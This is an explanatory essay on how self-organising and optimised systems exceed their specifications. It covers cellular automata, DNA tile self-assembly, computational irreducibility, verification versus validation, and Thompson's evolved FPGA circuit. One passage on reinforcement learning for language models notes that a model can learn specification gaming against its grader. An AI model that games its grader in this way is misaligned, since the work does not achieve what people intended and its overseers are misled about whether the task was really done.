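# How self-organising systems exceed their designers' specifications, and how their behaviour is verified

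## Intentions, written specifications and systems that organise themselves

Engineers usually design a machine part by part, deciding what each piece does and how it joins the next, and the behaviour of the whole follows from those decisions. For some systems, the designers instead set local rules, a stock of components or a score to maximise, and the structure forms through interaction among the parts or through a long automatic search. Examples include robot swarms, evolved electronic circuits and the neural networks inside current AI models. Because nobody planned the finished structure, engineers have no plan from which to work out its behaviour, and such systems can do things that their designers neither requested nor ruled out. The practical problem is to establish what such a system will do before people depend on it.

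People often blur three things when they talk about what a machine is "supposed to do". The *intention* is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. The *specification* is the set of requirements they have written or coded, as rules, tests, a reward function or a formal property. The *mechanism* is whatever produces the system's behaviour.

Suppose a town wants traffic lights that adjust themselves. The council's intention is that people get across town quickly and that nobody gets stuck. The specification, written in the contract, is that the average wait at each junction must stay under 30 seconds. The mechanism is a counter in each light, which turns a road's signal green once three cars have queued on that road.

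When a human contractor builds the whole thing by hand, the gap between intention and specification often does little harm. The contractor reads "average wait under 30 seconds", knows perfectly well that no driver should sit at a red light for twenty minutes, and designs accordingly. A search program has no such background knowledge. It responds to the score that somebody wrote, and the unwritten part of the intention affects the result only if it gets in by some other route. (With language models it partly does, since they learn from human writing, which is full of unstated expectations.)

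### Self-organisation

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought the term "self-organizing" into science. Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, knows of a few older passing mentions but dates the first sustained use in print to Ashby's 1947 paper *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*. Ashby argued there, against a common view, that a machine can be determinate, with each state fixing the next, and still undergo spontaneous changes in its internal organisation. He saw much evidence that the nervous system does both.

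Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that determines a system's next state from its present one. According to Shalizi's summary, Ashby's 1947 paper shows how this rule can appear to change when some of the variables are step functions of the others. Such a variable stays constant for a long time, then jumps when another crosses a threshold, after which the rest of the system behaves differently. Ashby's homeostat, an electrical device, reset its own connections at random whenever its variables left a safe range. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), attributes the homeostat's ability to reorganise entirely to that random resetting, not to any innate drive towards change.

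By 1962 Ashby had concluded that, strictly speaking, no system organises itself. If the rule governing a system seems to change with the system's current state, the actual rule is a larger one that stays the same. If the rule changes with an outside input, the change came from outside. Redefining the system to include the source of that input only brings back the first case.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a similar conclusion from thermodynamics. His address to a 1959 symposium in Chicago, reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), opens with the thesis "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, cannot fall in a sealed region. A system sealed off alone therefore cannot become more ordered, and one sealed in with its surroundings can do so only if the surroundings lose at least as much order as it gains. Von Foerster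 kept the term anyway, but only for systems in constant contact with an environment that supplies them with energy and order.

He also proposed measuring a system's order as R = 1 − H/Hm, where H is the system's entropy and Hm is the greatest entropy it could have. R is zero at maximum disorder and one when the position of a single element determines the positions of all the others. A system organises itself while R rises. That can happen because H falls, or because Hm grows while H stays constant, for instance when a system takes in new elements and each takes an orderly place. In a 1961 handout quoted on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby objected that Hm can grow only if someone redefines the system, and he counted only a fall in H as self-organisation.

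That dispute is about where the observer draws the system's boundary. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, take the point further with a toy system of four states (a1, a2, b1 and b2). The states' probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy here means uncertainty about the state, measured in bits (H = −Σ p log₂ p). Whether it rises or falls depends on how the observer groups the states.

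| Description the observer chooses | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| All four states separately | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| {a1, a2} against {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| {a1, b1} against {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The same change counts as self-organisation in the middle row and as its opposite in the other two. Gershenson and Heylighen find the same thing in a simulated swarm. Its agents start at rest, scattered over the space, then gather while adjusting their speeds to avoid colliding, so their positions become more orderly and their velocities less so. On this view almost any changing system can count as self-organising under a suitable description, but that description is more useful for some systems than for others. It helps little with a car, whose parts do not change their behaviour over time, and a good deal with a swarm of robots. Gershenson gives both examples in *A General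 Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* and adds that some of the behaviour of any engineered self-organising system does not come from the designer.

For engineering purposes, self-organisation can be defined as the formation of overall order through interactions among parts, none of which follows a plan of the whole. The observer's choice of which properties to consider still matters in practice, because whoever writes a specification has to make it too. For example, a requirement about the final positions of the robots in a swarm does not specify their speeds.

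### A moving object that no rule mentions

The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the standard small example, which became famous through Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. The Game of Life runs on an unlimited square grid. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, four along the sides and four at the corners. At every step all cells change together, by these rules:

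- A live cell with no live neighbours, or only one, dies.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and any other dead cell stays dead.

That is the complete mechanism. The pattern below, the glider, starts with five live cells (O):

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
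. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three have two or three and survive. Two dead cells come alive because they have exactly three live neighbours, one at the left end of the second row and the other just below the middle of the third. In each later step, two cells also die and two come alive. After the second step, the pattern is a mirror image of the original, slightly displaced. After the fourth, it has its original shape and orientation again, one cell lower and one cell further right. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this cycle forever.

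The cells themselves cannot move. The rules contain no term for motion, direction or an object, yet they fully determine the glider. Properties that follow from the rules, but that an observer can derive only by working through the steps, are weakly emergent.

Conway wanted rules that would make the population unpredictable, and he chose them only after long experiment, but they still surprised him. He had followed one five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 moves without learning its fate. He also conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and Gardner's column carried his offer of $50 to the first person to prove or disprove it by the end of the year. Bill Gosper of MIT disproved it with a "glider gun", a pattern that fires out gliders indefinitely, according to Stanford's page on *The Game of Life*. Conway was wrong about what his own four lines of rules allowed, and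 designers of systems with millions of parts are no more likely to be right about theirs.

### Assembly and optimisation

Neither Life nor *self-assembly*, in which parts join by local rules, has a goal or a score. Von Foerster described shaking a box of light cubes with magnets on their faces, packed among tiny glass pebbles so that the cubes can slide. If every cube has its north poles outward, the cubes repel one another and stay scattered. If half of them have a single south face, nearly all the cubes pair up. If each cube has north on the three faces around one corner and south on the three around the opposite corner, an elaborate structure should appear. He called the principle "order from noise". The shaking supplies undirected energy, and the magnets hold the joins that fit. The logic is sound, but the account reads as a thought experiment, since the before and after pictures are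 drawings by his colleague Gordon Pask.

A *self-optimising system* gets its structure from a search that keeps whatever scores better. Nothing in von Foerster's box compares one heap of cubes with another and throws the worse one away. Ashby would probably have resisted the distinction, since he held that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted on the Principia Cybernetica Web). Both processes do discard most of the possible arrangements, but the standard in the box comes from the magnets, while in most genetic algorithms, as Gershenson notes, the measure of fitness comes from outside. Predicting an optimised system therefore requires knowing what the score rewards, as well as which arrangements the parts allow.

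Genetic algorithms are the oldest of the three optimisers that matter most here. The programmer encodes a possible solution as a string of symbols. For the town's traffic lights, this could be a list of thresholds, one per junction. The computer generates a population of random strings and scores each with a *fitness function*, which could give higher scores for shorter average waits in a simulated rush hour. Strings with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The program makes offspring by splicing together pieces of two parents and changing a few symbols at random, then scores the new generation. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best string may work very well, although no person chose its contents and the algorithm produces no explanation of them.

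In reinforcement learning, a single learner improves by trial and error. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a number computed by the designers' code. The designers don't write the policy themselves but use training to search for the one with the highest expected total reward. Textbooks write this total as E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one common method, the program lets the policy act, compares the resulting rewards with its predictions, and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to better results than expected more likely.

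Developers train a language model first to predict text and later with reinforcement learning. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, it receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning, with the model itself as the policy. The reward comes from a *grader*, which may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a model that marks answers against a written list of criteria. The grader is in effect the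 specification at this stage. Training does not directly correct anything the grader fails to detect, so the model can learn specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that both the system and the specification serve the intention in real use. A system can pass verification but fail validation, and the town's traffic lights are an example that needs only simple arithmetic.

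In one hour, 600 cars go through a junction, and 599 of them wait ten seconds each. The remaining driver arrives alone on a side street, where the signal turns green only once three cars have queued, and waits twenty minutes for two more. The total wait is 5,990 plus 1,200 seconds, so the average is just under 12 seconds. The contract allowed an average of 30 seconds. An inspector would be right to pass the lights, because they work as designed and meet the specification.

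The council wanted nobody to get stuck, but a driver was stuck for twenty minutes. Longer or more careful checking against the contract would not reveal this fault, because a twenty-minute wait does not breach it. Someone has to watch the junction or ask the drivers, and compare the result with what the council wanted. The opposite can also happen: lights with an average wait of 31 seconds and no long delays would fail verification, but the town might be happy with them.

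## What it means for a result to exceed its specification

The town's traffic lights left a driver stuck for twenty minutes without breaking their contract. The glider crosses a grid whose rules contain no term for motion. Both systems did something that nobody had written down, but only the driver has grounds for complaint. People use "exceeding the specification" for at least three different situations:

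- The structure is richer than its description. A few short rules produce something large or intricate, and the designers may be delighted with it.
- The specification permits the behaviour, but the designers did not intend it, as with the stuck driver.
- The behaviour depends on features of the world that the specification never modelled. Suppose the lights count cars with a camera, and the low winter sun blinds it for half an hour each morning. Neither the contract nor the simulation in which the engineers chose the thresholds contains a sun.

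### Intended, permitted and actual behaviour

We can use sets to define precisely the gap between what a specification permits and what its designers intend. Let I be the set of behaviours that the designers would accept, P the set that the specification permits, and A the set that the system can show in use. For the traffic lights, a behaviour is a complete record of an hour at the junction, including every arrival and every wait.

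| An hour at the junction | Permitted (P)? | Intended (I)? | Inspector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driver waits ten seconds | Yes | Yes | Pass, rightly |
| One driver waits twenty minutes, and the average is 12 seconds | Yes | No | Pass, wrongly |
| Every driver waits 31 seconds | No | Yes | Fail, though the town is happy |
| Every driver waits ten minutes | No | No | Fail, rightly |

The gap is the set (A ∩ P) \ I, the behaviours that the system can produce and the specification permits but the designers would reject. Verification tries to show that A lies inside P. The council wants A to lie inside I, which a successful verification guarantees only if P lies inside I, meaning that every permitted behaviour is acceptable.

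The council could shrink P by adding a clause that no driver may wait longer than three minutes. The existing lights would then fail inspection, but they would keep trapping drivers until somebody rebuilt them. Or the engineers could shrink A by adding a timer that turns any signal green after two minutes, however short the queue. That would free the stuck driver without changing the contract. The set I is harder to work with because nobody has a list of its members. People mostly discover that a behaviour lies outside it when they see the behaviour.

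The blinded camera is a problem with A. Engineers usually work out what a system can do from a model of it and its surroundings, so they verify the behaviours in the model. If the real system responds to something the model leaves out, the real A contains behaviours that the modelled A lacks, and the verification does not cover them. The classic case is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s, which relied on physical properties of its chip that ordinary digital design ignores.

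### A million tiles from 32 types

The theory of self-assembly gives exact answers to how much richer a structure can be than its description, because its parts are simple enough to count. In *The Program-Size Complexity of Self-Assembled Squares*, Rothemund and Winfree (2000) asked how many kinds of tile are needed for a square of a given size, and nothing else, to assemble itself.

In the Tile Assembly Model, the designer chooses a finite set of types of square tile and has an unlimited supply of each. The tiles cannot rotate. Each side of a tile has a label and a bonding strength of 0, 1 or 2, and two sides bond only if their labels match. Growth begins from a single seed tile. Other tiles join one at a time, each only if the strengths of its bonds to its neighbours add up to at least a fixed threshold, called the temperature. Growth ends when no further tile can join. The tiles were inspired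 by DNA molecules with four "sticky ends", short strands that bind to matching strands on other molecules.

If the threshold is 1, any single bond will hold a tile. A square of side N in which all neighbours bond then needs N² tile types, one for each position. With fewer, some type must occur at two positions. The chain of tiles that grew from one position to the other could then grow again from the second, repeatedly, so the assembly would extend past the edge of the square.

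With a threshold of 2, a tile held by weak bonds needs two of them at once. That small change lets a tile respond to a combination of neighbours, which is enough for arithmetic. Rothemund and Winfree give a set of seven types that counts in binary. The tiles along the bottom edge all stand for the digit 0. Those up the right-hand edge each pass a carry of one into their row. Four "rule tiles" fill the rest, and each can join only when the tile below it and the tile to its right are both in place:

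| Digit below | Carry from the right | Digit this tile shows | Carry passed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | No |
| 1 | No | 1 | No |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | No |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

If a row reads 0011, which is three in binary, the tiles above it join from right to left as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the new row reads 0100, which is four. Each row's number is one more than that of the row below it, although no tile contains a number larger than one.

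To build a square, the counter has to stop at the right height. For a side of 1,000, which has ten digits in binary, the construction starts with a block nine tiles across. The block's top row encodes a starting number, which the formula sets at 18, or 000010010. A fixed-width version of the counter then counts from 18 to 512, using two rows for each number, one to add and one to copy. Those 495 numbers take up about 990 rows, and the starting block supplies nearly all the rest. At 512 the leftmost digit rolls over and the counting stops. Meanwhile, a diagonal chain of tiles grows from the foot of the counter, moving one column sideways for each row up, which makes the width equal to the height. Blank tiles fill the space on either side of the chain.

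| Method | Tile types for side N | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1, all neighbours bonded | N² | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold 1, a comb shape with some neighbours unbonded | 2N − 1 | 1,999 |
| Threshold 2, with a numbered tile for each step along the edge | N + 3 | 1,003 |
| Threshold 2, with a binary counter | ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 22 | 32 |

Doubling the side of the square from 1,000 to 2,000 tiles requires one more tile type. A square with a side of a million tiles contains a trillion tiles and requires 42 types. The parts listed in Rothemund and Winfree's proof add up to one more than the total they give, but this doesn't affect the argument.

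Rothemund and Winfree also proved that almost every N requires at least a constant times log N / log log N tile types. In 2001 Adleman, Cheng, Goel and Huang matched this bound by writing N in a base larger than two, so that each tile type in the starting row encodes more than one bit.

Squares are a special case, because a single number describes one completely. Soloveichik and Winfree's *Complexity of Self-Assembled Shapes* covers every connected shape. It measures a shape by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that lists the shape's positions. If n is the smallest number of tile types that can build the shape at some scale, then n log n is between about 1/4 and 15 times that length, give or take a fixed amount. Shapes that take a long program to describe therefore need more tile types than shapes that take a short one. A magnified copy of a shape can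 need fewer types than the original, because it gives the tiles room to carry out the computation that determines the shape.

### Where the information comes from

Self-assembly can look like a way of getting something for nothing, but a bound on information rules that out. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, which *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains informally as the length of the shortest program in your favourite programming language that prints the object. Then

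K(outcome) ≤ K(rules, starting state, running time, outside inputs) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system. The proof takes a few lines. Write one simulator that can run any system of the relevant kind. Its length is fixed, and that length is c. Give the simulator the rules, the starting state, the number of steps and a record of everything that came in from outside, and it prints the outcome. The simulator and its inputs together are a program that prints the outcome, so the shortest such program cannot be longer.

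Soloveichik and Winfree use this argument for one half of their theorem. They show that 4n⌈log₂ 4n⌉ + 16n bits are enough to describe any system of n tile types. For the 32 types that build the large square, that comes to 1,408 bits. A list of the square's million positions would be much longer, but almost all of it would be repetition, so the square contains very little algorithmic information.

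Many outcomes contain more information than the part of the system that the designers wrote. The bound implies that the extra information entered the system some other way, and it is usually possible to find out how.

Some of what the specification leaves out comes from physics. A tile needs two neighbours before it can join because of the threshold, which is a property of the surroundings and isn't written in the tile's labels. Rothemund and Winfree note that the same seven counter tiles at a threshold of 1 produce "many disordered assemblies", because a tile can then join even if it clashes with one of its neighbours. If the specification is just the list of tile types, it permits both the orderly pattern and the disordered ones, and the threshold determines which of them lie in A. The model is also an idealisation, which follows from the physics of DNA tiles only in the limit of strong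 bonds and scarce free tiles. Real tiles sometimes stick in the wrong place. Experimenters cut the error rate from 10% per tile in 2004 to 0.05% in 2010, but at the lower rate a square of a million tiles would still contain about 500 errors.

Those errors are also an example of noise adding information. Tiles arrive in random order, but with the right threshold the order doesn't affect the counter's pattern. At the lower threshold, chance determines which of many disordered assemblies grows, so a full description of the result has to include the outcomes of those random events.

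Inputs from outside a system can supply nearly all the information that determines the result. *Reducing Tile Complexity for the Self-Assembly of Scaled Shapes Through Temperature Programming* (2009) describes a fixed set of tile types that can build a scaled-up version of any shape. The experimenter raises and lowers the temperature in a planned sequence, whose length is proportional to that of a program for the shape. This sequence encodes the shape, and the tiles contain no information about it. Training data has a similar role in a language model. The training code is short, and most of what distinguishes the finished model from any other network of the same size came from the text.

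Running time is on the list because the moment of stopping can itself be information. The seven-tile counter never stops on its own. Someone who halts it at row 1,000 gets a row that spells 1,000 in binary, but they supplied those ten digits by choosing when to stop. Apart from this, computation adds no algorithmic information. It makes explicit what was implicit, which can be very useful. For example, a large number and the rules of arithmetic determine the number's prime factors, but someone who needs the factors still has to compute them.

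The bound applies to mechanisms that produce an outcome, but not to specifications that only rule outcomes out. "Any sequence of a thousand digits" is a very short requirement, and most of the sequences that satisfy it have no short description. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* gives a more surprising example, a finite set of tiles that can cover an infinite plane with all their edges matching. In every such covering, each N × N patch has a Kolmogorov complexity of at least c₁N − c₂, where c₁ is positive. The information in a patch therefore grows without limit as the patch gets larger, even though the requirement has a fixed length. So no program can print a complete covering, and anyone laying one would need an endless supply of choices from elsewhere. Engineers who write a requirement and leave a search program to satisfy it are in a similar but milder position, since much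 of the result comes from the search and its inputs.

### Outcomes that only running the system reveals

Even when all the information is present in the rules and the starting state, extracting it may take a long time. There is a well-known argument that for some systems nobody can do better than to run them and see. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. The rules and the starting state fix every later state.
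2. Someone who wants to know what the system will be like after a million steps must either work through the million steps or find a shortcut, a calculation that takes far less work.
3. For some systems there is no shortcut.
4. The system in question is one of these, and the feature that people care about is as hard to calculate as the full state.
5. So nobody can find out about that feature except by running the system, or by a calculation of about the same length.

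The philosopher Mark Bedau's concept of weak emergence, which the glider illustrates, depends on this kind of reasoning. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called the absence of a shortcut *computational irreducibility*. He argued that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists find complex systems hard to model.

The best evidence that no shortcut exists comes from rules that can imitate any computer, such as Conway's Life and "rule 110", which operates on a single row of cells. Given a suitable starting pattern, such a system will carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for it would be a shortcut for all computations. The evidence for other systems is much weaker. Wolfram's claim that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability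 of complex systems*, by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, also calls the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose", since it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram allowed that an irreducible system may have some "superficial reducibility", and Israeli and Goldenfeld could find no sharp line between that and genuine reducibility.

A rule can lack a general shortcut even when particular patterns have one. Life's rule is irreducible, but a lone glider is easy to predict. It repeats its cycle every four steps, so after a million steps it will have moved 250,000 cells down and as many across. Working through one cycle is enough to predict the rest. Proofs of irreducibility concern the hardest starting states, which a designer may never use.

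The feature people care about can be easier to calculate than the full state, although the argument relies most on the claim that it is just as hard. An office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010) the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the room remains predictable, and people can set a thermostat without knowing where the molecules are.

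### Predictable descriptions at a coarser scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how widely this reply applies in an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They used the simplest family of automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram had sorted automata into four classes: those that settle down, form repeating or nested patterns, look random, or mix random and regular behaviour.

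Their method was to group the cells into blocks of N and to replace every block by a single symbol. Several different blocks could share a symbol, which is where detail disappears. They then looked for a new, coarser rule for the symbols that would agree with the original exactly. If C stands for the replacement of blocks by symbols, f for the original rule and g for the coarser one, the requirement is

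C(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(C(a))

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. In words, running the original for N·t steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for t steps. No approximation is allowed. Most choices of block and symbol fail, and then the only thing to do is to try another.

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules, with examples from all four classes. They found none for the other 16, which were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical variants, and did not know whether this was due to limited computing power or something deeper. Their longer paper argues that the chance of finding a coarse version approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

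The figure of 240 includes rules whose coarse versions save work, because they have fewer cells and take fewer steps, but are about as complicated as the originals. For example, rule 105 has rule 150 as a coarse version, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe the two as comparable in complexity. The argument depends on whether a rule without a shortcut can have a coarse version that has one.

Rule 146 produces patterns that seem random, but a coarse version of it is easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every solid run of ones loses one cell at each end per step. Each step of the coarse rule covers three steps of rule 146. If a row contains a run of 30 ones that exactly fills ten blocks, and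 every other block contains at least one 0, then after 15 steps of rule 146 no block consists entirely of ones. The coarse rule gives no information about anything narrower than a block, which includes most of what makes rule 146 look random. Nor has anyone shown that rule 146 is irreducible.

Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility. Yet it has a predictable coarse version, rule 0, which turns everything to 0 in one step. They took blocks of five cells and wrote 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for all the others. Rule 110 never generates 01010, so the block can occur only in the starting row, and the coarse version predicts only that this pattern will not come back. *Prediction* says that rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable", which greatly overstates the result. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to keep more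 detail by using blocks of six, they managed to reduce the 64 possible blocks only to 63 symbols.

They also constructed a more substantial case by putting two rules side by side. Each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, yet anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. The example is artificial, but it proves that an informative prediction about part of a system can be possible even when its full state is irreducible. Anyone who claims that a particular feature has no predictive shortcut therefore has to argue for that feature, because the lack of a shortcut for the full state is not enough in general. Experiments on 256 tiny rules cannot settle how often the systems people actually build have rich and useful coarse descriptions.

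The result for rule 110 may be more useful to an engineer than to a physicist. A statement that some pattern never appears is a poor theory of a system, but many safety requirements take that form.

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost detail. Some is redundant, because the system would do the same thing whichever of the merged blocks it started from. Other detail makes a difference that can spread through the original system without limit, but that the chosen symbols never show. A complicated rule can end up with a simple coarse version only by discarding the second kind. Whether the loss matters depends on what the observer wanted to know, much as the observer's grouping of states decided whether Gershenson and Heylighen's toy system became more or less orderly.

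In the traffic-light example, a coarse model might predict the average wait at every junction in town very accurately and still miss the driver stuck on a side street, because averaging removes details such as a single car's wait.

In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm argues that designers can learn what kinds of pattern and event a complex system will produce, but not exactly when or where. He compares this with weather forecasting, which works for tomorrow and, roughly, for a season, but much less well for the times in between. Such knowledge is useful when the designer's intention concerns kinds of event, but it is not enough when a single event at the wrong moment would be a disaster.

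### The objection that the rules entail everything

A sceptic may say that nothing exceeds its specification, because the rules, the starting state and the inputs entail everything the system does. Conway's rules already implied the glider before anyone saw it. On this view, saying that a system "exceeded" its specification means only that people were surprised.

The sceptic is largely right about structure, and the information bound is much the same point in mathematical form. But the people who write a set of rules may not be able to work out everything that follows from it. Rothemund and Winfree show that adding 22 tile types to a suitable set that builds a square of side N gives a set that builds a square of side N + 2·2ᴺ. Starting from a side of 10 tiles, the next square has a side of 2,058 tiles, and the number of tiles along the side of the one after that has 620 digits. More generally,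 the largest square that a set of n types can uniquely produce grows faster than any computable function of n. No program can therefore take the number of tile types and return a guaranteed upper limit on the size of the square, except perhaps when the number is small. A designer may have the complete list of types, all of them simple, and still have no advance limit on how large the result will be. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, defines emergence by this situation, in which people have a description of the local rules and still cannot describe the phenomena completely.

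In the stuck driver's case, the objection rests on confusing the mechanism with the specification. The rule about three queuing cars and the traffic that day together entail the twenty-minute wait, but the contract, which is the specification, neither requires nor rules out such a wait.

The blinded camera is a harder case for the sceptic, because even the rules that the engineers wrote for the mechanism do not entail what happened unless they are combined with the optics of the lens and the position of the sun. The sceptic can reply that these are also part of the rules, much as Ashby attributed every apparent change in a system's rule to a larger, unchanging one. This reply is consistent, but it changes what "specification" means. Nobody wrote a specification that includes all the relevant physics, and the town's inspector could not check the lights against one.

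## Evolved circuits and programs that use what their designers left out

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a real example of a system that, like the invented traffic camera blinded by the winter sun, depends on something left out of its specification. Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to find a circuit that could tell two tones apart. He loaded each candidate onto a physical chip and measured its output instead of simulating it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the experiment.

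### Thompson's tone discriminator

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours or pass a neighbour's signal across unchanged. A string of 1,800 bits set up all 100 cells, and the genetic algorithm evolved a population of 50 such strings.

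The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson supplied no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit count ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the 1 kHz wave repeats every millisecond and the 10 kHz wave every tenth of a millisecond. Many people thought such fast parts couldn't measure such a slow signal without a clock or outside components.

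To score a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If iₜ is the integrator's reading for burst t, the fitness was proportional to

| k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones. Because of the absolute value, either tone could give the high output.

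The constants k₁ and k₂ keep circuits that merely copy their input to their output from scoring above zero. Such circuits have about the same average voltage for both tones, so they should score zero. But when both constants were 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the measurement gave them a slightly positive score, and the search could not get past them. Thompson measured the effect and brought their score back to zero by setting k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, a difference of less than 1%. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had also failed. Thompson stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

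The best circuit in the population went through these stages:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
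| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady low, apart from rare spikes | Steady high, apart from rare spikes |
| About 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

At generation 220 the copied wave already carried a ripple faster than the chip's maximum rate of switching between logical states. The cells were behaving as amplifiers, which is what logic gates physically are. Digital designers keep these amplifiers fully on or fully off nearly all the time, but Thompson's score did not require that. By generation 2,550 the waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. The run took two to three weeks, mostly because each candidate needed five seconds of testing.

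### Which cells mattered

Thompson then looked for the working part of the circuit. A program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and kept the change if performance did not suffer. Some cells had so little effect that the automatic score missed it, and for those he watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. In the end 32 cells mattered. (Popular accounts often say 37.)

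Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. According to the paper, fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a small delay, although retellings tend to suggest that the circuit failed whenever any of these cells was changed. Fixing the function of one cell at the bottom right did cripple the circuit, even though the function's result was not routed anywhere. However, two working signal lines ran across that cell. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

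Later measurements helped explain these cells, but the circuit's main timing mechanism proved much harder to find. All the unconnected cells lay on or beside the path of signals whose exact delay was critical, and altering those delays in a simulation had a similar effect to fixing the cells. The output changes only when the input wave falls. While the input is high, the feedback loops settle within about 20 nanoseconds and then show no activity that any probe could detect. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output correctly indicates whether the input had been high for 500 microseconds or 50. Some physical quantity must therefore change slowly while the logic is static. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention as a possibility parasitic capacitance (the small, unplanned capacity of wires and transistors to store charge). Neither a simulation nor a copy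 built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

The measurements did not explain how the circuit keeps time, but they did address a practical worry about its reliability, which is that after months of good behaviour it might drift into some odd state that no five-second test could reveal. This is very unlikely, because the loops return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

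### Temperature, position and the cost of freedom

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly within five degrees of that temperature. For tones not used during evolution, its output was steady and high above 4.5 kHz, and steady and low below 1.6 kHz. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

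Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect performance in the new region, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. He then moved this new population back to the original region. Its best circuit got worse, and again a different one worked perfectly.

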